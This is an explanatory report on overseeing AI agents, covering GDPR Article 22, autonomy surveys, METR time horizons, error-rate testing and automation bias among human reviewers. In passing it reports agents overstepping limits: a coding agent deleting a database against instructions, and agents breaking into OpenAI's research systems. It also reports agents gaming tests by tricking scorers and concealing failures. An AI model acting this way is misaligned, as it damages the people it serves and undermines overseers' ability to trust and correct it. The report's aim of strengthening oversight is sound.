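In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan and sends it to a bank, which decides whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse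 the loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the outcome depended on this finding about what banks did in practice. The court was also worried about a gap in protection, since people have a right to learn about the logic of an automated decision only if Article 22 covers it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they have never invoked it, and that the ruling extends it to companies that only supply a score.

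The judgment was about a credit agency, but the reasoning should worry anyone whose staff approve whatever an agent recommends. Suppose an agent recommends which loan applicants to reject, and an employee follows it in 998 cases out of 1,000. The process is at level 2 on paper, yet the recommendation is doing very nearly what the SCHUFA score did. (A $60 refund is unlikely to affect anyone significantly enough for Article 22 to matter.)

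Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, AK Europa reports, but *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, says the proposal was absent from an early compromise draft among the member states. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects the European Parliament's position in February 2027. The existing rule stays in force until the institutions agree.

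The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states require a person to make certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI to review treatment requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or cut back treatment as medically unnecessary. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A director who only copies the software's answer would break this rule, so it directly addresses the problem in the SCHUFA case. Medical devices and financial markets are subject to further rules.

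### Where people draw the line

Choudhuri and colleagues asked their 448 Microsoft developers to describe, in their own words, where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle. Three AI models sorted the 1,535 answers, each about one kind of task, by the highest level of autonomy the developer would tolerate. Two researchers then coded a sample by hand and largely agreed with the models.

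In 74% of answers, the developer kept approval or something stricter. In 10% they accepted a veto, and in 16% they accepted full automation. When developers were willing to give up approval, then, they were more often willing to give up the veto too. The 74% is probably a little high, because about 8% of answers fell between two levels and the researchers counted them at the lower one.

Developers accepted much more autonomy for some kinds of work than for others. Compared with development work such as coding, the odds of accepting more autonomy were 67% higher for testing, code review and security, 58% lower for design and planning, and 67% lower for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. Developers also accepted less autonomy for tasks they identified with, and more if they had experience with AI or were comfortable taking risks.

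Some of the survey's other results count against setting levels of autonomy by asking staff. The survey's closest measure of how serious an error would be was how valuable developers thought a task was, and this had no detectable effect. Feeling accountable made developers less willing to let AI move from suggesting to acting, but had no clear effect on whether they gave up approving its actions. Demanding work made them more willing to give up approval. Overworked employees may have good reasons for wanting less to approve, but their workload doesn't reduce the harm from an agent's mistakes.

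Together, the measured factors, including the kind of work, explained only about 7% of the variation in the answers. Adding consistent differences between individuals raised that to 49%, so two developers may disagree about the same task for reasons the survey didn't capture. The developers all worked for one company that is keen on AI, and about 15% of those invited responded. The researchers also dropped 412 people who had written too little to classify.

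*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025), a Stanford survey, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. In 47 of the occupations, the most common preference was for an equal partnership between worker and agent. These answers are good evidence of which tasks people want to hand over, but weaker evidence of which are safe to hand over, because dull work isn't always low-risk.

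Companies seem more willing than the Microsoft developers to go without approval, at least for some changes. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, in which this share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The title is misleading, because the figures count respondents whose organisations already let agents make certain production changes based on automated tests alone, or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, 32% already allowed it, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building towards it. Both percentages exclude organisations with no autonomous agents.

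The fall from July to August is weak evidence that opinions changed. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of around nine percentage points either way, and neither survey was random, because respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. VentureBeat also recruited a separate group each month, and people with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group.

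Plumb notes that the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, and that the share of agent-using organisations expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. The different mix of job roles therefore can't explain the whole change. But a significance test only accounts for chance variation and can't correct for differences in which readers responded. VentureBeat would have needed to survey the same companies twice to find out whether they had changed their minds.

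In the August results, 61% of respondents whose organisations test their AI before release reported at least one case in the past year in which a system passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. This could explain some caution, though it isn't a failure rate, since a company with one failure in a thousand releases counts the same as a company with fifty. The result suggests that a company should measure its automated tests before letting them replace a reviewer, as Ghanem's conditions require.

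### The case against fully autonomous agents

Grading tasks assumes that some may be fully automated. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Hugging Face, reject a version of that idea in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*. They rank agents by how much control people hand over, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs its own new code. They then consider how handing over more control affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and security.

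Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge benefits at every level of autonomy, including speed and help with tedious work. But they conclude that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that one risk can worsen another. An agent needs access to someone's accounts and files to be useful, and that access makes a mistake or a hijacking worse. Safety worries them most, because a physical or financial injury can outweigh any convenience. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking the warning against other systems. They would keep developing agents that leave people some control, but not those that can act outside any limits a person has set.

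The main reply is that an agent can perform a bounded task without approval and still be nothing like that. The reminder agent at level 5 sends reminders without asking anyone, but it can't decide to do something else. More generally, Ghanem describes an action envelope, in which an accountable person decides in advance which classes of action the agent may take and within what limits. Anything outside the envelope needs approval or is unavailable to the agent.

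Bounded tasks can also be difficult. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the rules banned human help. Ghanem reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and wrote accepted fixes for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. But the organisers had built the setting, so the result is good evidence for autonomy inside limits but little evidence about agents without them.

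Much of this disagreement comes from the word "fully". Mitchell and colleagues use it for an agent that no person constrains, whereas level 5 describes how a single task is done. Someone could therefore accept their conclusion and still automate the reminders.

People still disagree about whether the limits will hold. The coding agent deleted the database despite an instruction not to change anything. Removing its access to production data would have been a much better limit. An agent that can write and run its own code is harder to confine this way because its designers can't list in advance everything it might do, so Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest for such agents.

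Limits can also fail in combination. The reminder agent needs permission to read calendars and permission to send messages. Each looks harmless by itself, but together they allow the agent to email the title of a confidential meeting about redundancies to everyone on the guest list, including the people about to lose their jobs.

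## Measuring how often the agent is wrong

The grades in the shop's table set the highest level of autonomy worth considering for each task. Whether a particular agent should work at that level depends on how often it gets the task wrong. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but a good score isn't enough to decide this.

### What a time horizon measures

Perhaps the best-known measure of what an agent can do by itself is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks, or estimates how long they would need. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,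 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

This doesn't mean anyone can leave an agent alone for a week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents typically finish several times faster than people. Succeeding half the time is also a very low standard for unsupervised work, which may need a success rate of 99% or more.

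METR fits a curve to each model's results, and from it anyone can calculate the horizon at another success rate. METR (2026) gives the formula:

*horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

In the formula, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Those two figures give a β of about 0.58, which implies a 99% horizon of around 15 seconds.

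The 15-second figure is only a rough estimate, because a few failures on very easy tasks can change the whole curve. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to nine hours. With those figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

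The 50% figures are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of an earlier set of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however one treated the human times, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The figure for any one model, which a buyer needs, is therefore less trustworthy than the trend.

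Giving the agent shorter tasks may help less than one would expect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes.

### Why the score may not carry over

METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly come with a clear test of success. Much paid work has neither feature. METR's November update therefore added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its research. Faisal reports that none of the models' designs was good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models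 that lead its index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Results varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Even among successful tasks expected to take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*).

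Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate 80% horizons on real work. By Faisal's account, the horizons were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, and part from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, a buyer who relied on the extrapolated figures would have expected far too much of the agents.

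An average can also hide which tasks an agent can do. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours, on tasks close to that length. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a score of 50% could therefore handle refunds almost perfectly or fail at nearly all of them, so the shop has to test it on refunds.

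### How errors add up over a long task

A simple refund might take an agent five steps, while moving the shop's records to a new database might take a hundred. If every step has the same chance of success and a single mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing correctly is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for each step:

*chance of success = (success rate per step)^(number of steps)*

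| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will fail most 100-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it can make no more than about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The calculation assumes that a mistake at one step is equally likely whatever happened at the others, but real mistakes often cluster. Suppose the agent misreads the request in 1% of jobs, gets every step of those jobs wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of its jobs succeed.

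The results for Opus 4.6 don't fit a constant chance of error either. If the model had been equally likely to make an error in each minute's worth of human work, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's figure was a little over one hour, so the model failed more of the shorter tasks than it would have at a constant error rate.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it makes mistakes in 1% of steps but notices and fixes half of them, the lasting error rate is 0.5% per step and it completes 61% of 100-step jobs. If it fixes nine in ten, it completes 90%. Fixing mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them if the step can be undone, as when an agent rewrites code that fails a test. This doesn't apply to steps the agent can't take back, such as emailing a customer.

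Measuring the success rate on whole jobs is usually better than multiplying estimates for single steps, because the whole-job rate already accounts for errors that cluster together and errors the agent recovers from.

### The hardest task an agent can do reliably

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define an agent's autonomy as the most complex class of task that it completes at or above a success rate the user chooses. This measures what the agent can handle, but somebody still has to decide how much it may do.

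They start with records of agents working on benchmark tasks. Software groups the individual clicks and commands into meaningful steps, such as changing the layout of a document, and the number of steps is used as the measure of a task's complexity. They then calculate the agent's success rate at each level of complexity and find the highest level at which it meets the required rate. In their example, a user wants an 80% success rate on a programming task, but the task is too complex for the agent to achieve that. The system recommends splitting the task into simpler parts and giving those to the agent.

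The online shop could do the same with its returns. The agent might be right in 99.5% of three-step refunds but only 93% of eight-step exchanges. With a threshold of 99%, only the refunds would pass. Splitting each exchange into smaller parts would help only if a person or a reliable test checked the work between parts. Without checks, an exchange split into ten parts that each succeed 99% of the time would be correct only about 90% of the time.

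Scoring an agent by the highest level it passes can hide failures at lower levels. Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with simpler tasks when the work involved finding information or coordinating with others. An agent could therefore fail at level 3, pass at level 6, and still score 6. A cautious user would require it to pass at every level up to the one it will work at.

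The available results also come largely from programming. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks to American occupations and found them concentrated in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment. Management work is about 88% digital but made up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. So a company will have to collect its own results for most office tasks.

### How many clean cases are enough

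Suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 refunds and finds no errors. The agent might be perfect, but an agent that is wrong in 2% of cases would also pass this test about 13% of the time.

The chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − error rate)^*n*. This falls to 5% when the error rate is about 3/*n*, which gives a simple rule:

*no errors in n representative cases → error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence*

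It takes about 100 error-free refunds to show that the agent's error rate is below 3%, about 300 to show that it is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. By the same rule, even a perfect score on METR's 228 earlier tasks would have shown only that the error rate was below about 1.3%, and only for tasks like those.

The shop handles 500 refund requests a day, so it can collect 3,000 in six days, but checking them at four minutes each would take 200 hours. Any error the checker misses counts as a clean case, so a hurried check makes the agent look more accurate than it is.

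If the checker finds one error, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7, and the shop needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If the engineers change the agent to fix that error, they should restart the test with new cases, because retesting on the old ones mainly shows that they fixed the errors they already knew about.

The condition that the cases be representative is the hardest to meet. They should be a random sample of the work the agent will do, including blurry photos and angry messages. Running the agent ten times on one refund gives much less information than running it once on each of ten refunds.

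#### Rare errors that cost a lot

An error rate counts a $5 mistake and a $30,000 mistake equally. Suppose the agent wrongly refunds a $60 lamp in 1% of cases, which costs the shop an average of 60 cents per case. Suppose it also wrongly refunds a $30,000 wholesale order once in every 10,000 cases. That costs an average of $3 per case, five times as much, but a sample of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of including no wholesale mistakes.

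The shop can find such errors more efficiently by writing test cases for the situations it fears most, such as a wholesale order with one broken item, than by adding more random cases. It can record the results of these tests separately, since they show whether the agent can make the mistake but not how often the situation will arise. If an error would be ruinous and the shop can't collect enough cases to rule it out, capping the size of refunds protects it better than a good test result.

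#### Cases that change after the test

The 3/*n* rule covers only cases like those in the sample. Later cases may differ because a courier changes its records, as in the earlier example, or because customers learn which stories get refunds. The supplier may also replace the model behind the agent, leaving the shop with an agent it hasn't tested.

The shop should therefore repeat the test after any major change and keep checking a random sample in between. If staff check 50 refunds a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, the first week's sample has a 92% chance of including an error. If the rate rises to only 1%, the chance is 39%, and the problem could easily go unnoticed for several weeks.

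### Actions nobody authorised

An agent can also reach the right result by doing something it had no permission to do. It might correctly refund the lamp after looking through another customer's account. Someone who checks only the refund would mark the case as a success.

An agent that cheats on a test by tricking the scoring system appears to have done the task, which inflates ordinary scores. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some because they were easy to cheat on.

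METR also flags suspicious runs using software and manual checks, and has people review them before finalising the results. A company's own tests need a similar check.

An error rate for finished tasks wouldn't include the damage that some unauthorised actions do well outside the task. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had broken into its research systems, and responded by taking one of its computing services for training offline. It restarted part of that work with stricter security, but for two weeks it held back one kind of training for the newest models it planned to release.

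The shop should therefore count unauthorised actions separately from wrong results, and look for them in the log of everything the agent did. The 3/*n* rule works for unauthorised actions too, but only if someone has read the logs of all *n* cases. Limiting the agent's access during testing also makes sense, since a test on live systems can do real damage.

### Running the agent beside people

Before letting the agent act, the shop can run it on live cases while employees continue to do the work, which engineers often call shadow mode. The agent receives each request and records what it would do, but it cannot pay anyone or send a message. An employee handles the same request without seeing the agent's answer, which might influence her own. A senior colleague then compares the two.

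Suppose the agent and the employees agree on 2,910 of 3,000 refunds. The senior colleague examines the other 90, without knowing whose answer is whose, and finds the agent wrong in 30 and the employee wrong in 60. The agent's error rate is then at least 1%, and the employees' at least 2%.

Both could also be wrong in the same way, so the colleague checks a random 300 of the cases on which they agreed. If she finds no errors, the rule still allows an error rate of up to 1% among all the cases on which they agreed, or about 29 more errors. The agent's true error rate on these 3,000 refunds could therefore be close to 2%. The shop needs that number to work out whether reviewing every refund is worth the cost.

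The trial also lets the shop compare the agent fairly with the people who do the job now. An agent that is wrong in 1% of cases falls well short of a 0.1% target, but it might still make fewer mistakes than they do. The shop would then have to consider whose mistakes cost more.

A silent trial can't show how customers would respond to the agent's messages, or what the agent would do if a payment failed. For tasks with many steps, the shop can let the agent act on a copy of its systems. After that, the agent can handle small refunds with an employee's approval, and the shop can raise the refund limit as the agent handles more cases without errors.

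This works for refunds because there are so many of them. If the shop makes three changes a week to its production database, it would need about 19 years to collect 3,000 cases. Rehearsing changes on a copy of the database would add some cases, but the shop would probably replace the agent long before it could show an error rate under 0.1%.

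## Testing whether a human reviewer would catch the errors

If the shop's agent gets 2% of its 500 daily refunds wrong, it makes about ten mistakes a day. The obvious protection is to have an employee approve every refund. How well this works depends on her catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that she notices and stops. If she catches 90%, about one bad refund a day gets past her, but if she catches 30%, about seven do, and the shop still pays her to review all 500.

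To find out whether a reviewer catches errors, somebody has to know which cases are wrong and see what the reviewer does with them. The approval rate alone isn't enough, because a high rate could mean either that reviewers barely look or that nearly all the requests are fine. Users of one coding agent, for example, approve about 93% of its requests.

### Deferring to the AI

The best evidence on automation bias in people using language models comes from medicine, where researchers have planted errors in the advice doctors receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors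 got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These averages cover all six cases, including three where both groups got sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

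Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had a baseline. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was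 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Citations attached to an AI's advice can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors to answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its citations. Seeing the AI's answer raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, though, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

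The researchers didn't assign the supportive citations at random, and a doctor who already doubted her answer may have been more likely to see support for another. The groups are also small. But the result is still a reason to worry about relying on explanations to make approval safe. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

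*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, provides more reassuring evidence. It compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot. But this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have caught.

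### Rare errors and hurried checks

The trial in Pakistan put errors in half of the recommendations shown to the group that got flawed advice, and Dratsch and colleagues put them in 30% of the later suggestions. A deployed agent might be wrong in 2% of cases, so errors do far more total damage in such experiments than they would in ordinary use. The experiments may also overstate how often reviewers catch errors, because a person who keeps encountering them has reason to look for more.

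*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* has a more realistic mix of right and wrong AI answers. In this 2026 lung pathology trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of those cases, pathologists adopted the wrong answer to the patient's detriment, by the researchers' strict definition. Those 12 are 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the AI's errors. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have got some of those cases wrong without any AI.

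A low error rate makes review harder because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people struggle to stay attentive when little happens. An employee who approves refunds all day sees about 49 good ones for every bad one, so she has little reason to keep looking closely.

She may not have time to look anyway. One employee with 500 refunds and an eight-hour day has about 58 seconds for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, as in the earlier example, the shop needs more than four people to check them all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so she may approve the refunds that most need a proper check without giving them one.

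Extra information doesn't help a reviewer if there is too much of it to read, as when a Citigroup trader overrode a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings. Showing the reviewer too little, such as only the agent's summary, is just as bad.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Bainbridge expected people's skills to fade as automation took over their work. The most-discussed evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen.

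In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

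Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had it.

The study was observational, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be regression to the mean (unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't rule out other differences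 between the two periods. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone.

A newer study didn't find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after. For the six experienced doctors, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside that range, so the Norwegian study would probably have detected a lasting drop of the same size.

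Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill after an average of 27 years in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, which is closer to a change of habit than to a loss of skill. The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

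The Polish setting is more relevant to a company, because its employees will keep using the agent. If their unassisted work gets worse, their ability to judge the agent's work might also get worse, although neither study tested that directly.

### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer can also introduce errors by overruling an agent that was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

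The AI in those experiments is now old, but trials with language models have found something similar. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but no better than the AI alone. A meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises, found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other, and approving an agent's work looks a lot like a handover.

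Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and offer a more hopeful explanation, that participants had little chance to learn. In a typical experiment, they completed about 30 tasks in one session and were never told whether they had been right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

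Berger and colleagues compared people working with an AI to the better of the two working alone. The combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse when people got explanations from the AI but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they got both. The second estimate is uncertain (its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that people would struggle to learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong, and the employee approving refunds usually isn't told.

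### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems make one another worse. (Mitchell and Ghosh also wrote the 2025 paper against fully autonomous agents.) Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, judging the agent's steps and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than she can read them, so she starts to approve them out of habit. As she does less of the work herself, she becomes less able to judge it.

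They add that training could reinforce this. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training on their approvals could produce agents that write more confidently and leave out more awkward details. That would make the next reviewer's job harder.

The evidence for the different steps varies a lot. For careless review, Mitchell and colleagues can cite studies of people using agents. In one, by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, experienced developers assumed that a coding agent's plan accurately described what it would do, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These reviewers took shortcuts, but showing that months of reviewing had made them worse would require following the same people over time.

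Most of the evidence for lasting decline comes from other research, including the Polish colonoscopy study, an experiment on writing essays with a chatbot, and decades of work on older automation, starting with Bainbridge. None of these involved an agent taking actions through tools. The training loop is a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". They cite research in which agents concealed their failures, but no case in which careless approvals had taught an agent to do so. Their argument is therefore stronger as a warning about how people review agents now than as a claim about the effects of that reviewing.

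Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in six groups:

- Friction makes the reviewer think before approving, for example by recording her own decision before she sees the agent's.
- Better decision design saves her attention for the actions that need it, and groups related actions so that she can judge them together.
- Monitoring looks for signs of poor review, such as approvals that get faster while the work gets harder.
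- Training includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- Scheduling limits fatigue through breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Role design gives the job to someone who knows the work, doesn't benefit from approving it, and isn't chasing a target for volume.

Many of these are sensible, but few are backed by much evidence for agents in particular. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answer first, yet most still abandoned a correct one when a citation seemed to support the AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that curb overreliance, and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

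Better warnings may help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which of them worked. The traffic light would also be less useful for errors that all the models share.

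Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already running. Berger and colleagues' results give the objection some support, but only where people find out when they were wrong, and planting errors is one way to tell them.

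### Measuring the catch rate

Airports already test their screeners this way. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same approach for people overseeing agents, and the shop could run it as follows.

1. Collect realistic errors. The 30 wrong refunds from the trial beside employees are a good start. Errors that somebody invents in an afternoon tend to be too obvious, which would inflate the catch rate.
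2. Plant them among real cases. Each should look like any other refund in the queue, but the software must block the payment if the employee approves it. She should know that the shop plants errors, though not which cases they are.
3. Record how many planted errors she catches, how many correct refunds she wrongly rejects, and how long she spends on each case. A senior colleague has to check her rejections of real refunds, because some of them will be genuine errors.
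4. Repeat the test at realistic volume. A quiet hour with 20 cases, half of them wrong, measures how well she can check. A full day's queue measures how well she does.

Planting five errors a day among 500 refunds would take 20 working days to reach 100. Suppose the employee catches 60 of them. The usual formula for the uncertainty is:

*95% interval ≈ catch rate ± 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / number of planted errors)*

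This gives 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate version, runs from 50% to 69%. With ten real errors a day, she would miss between three and five. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 planted errors.

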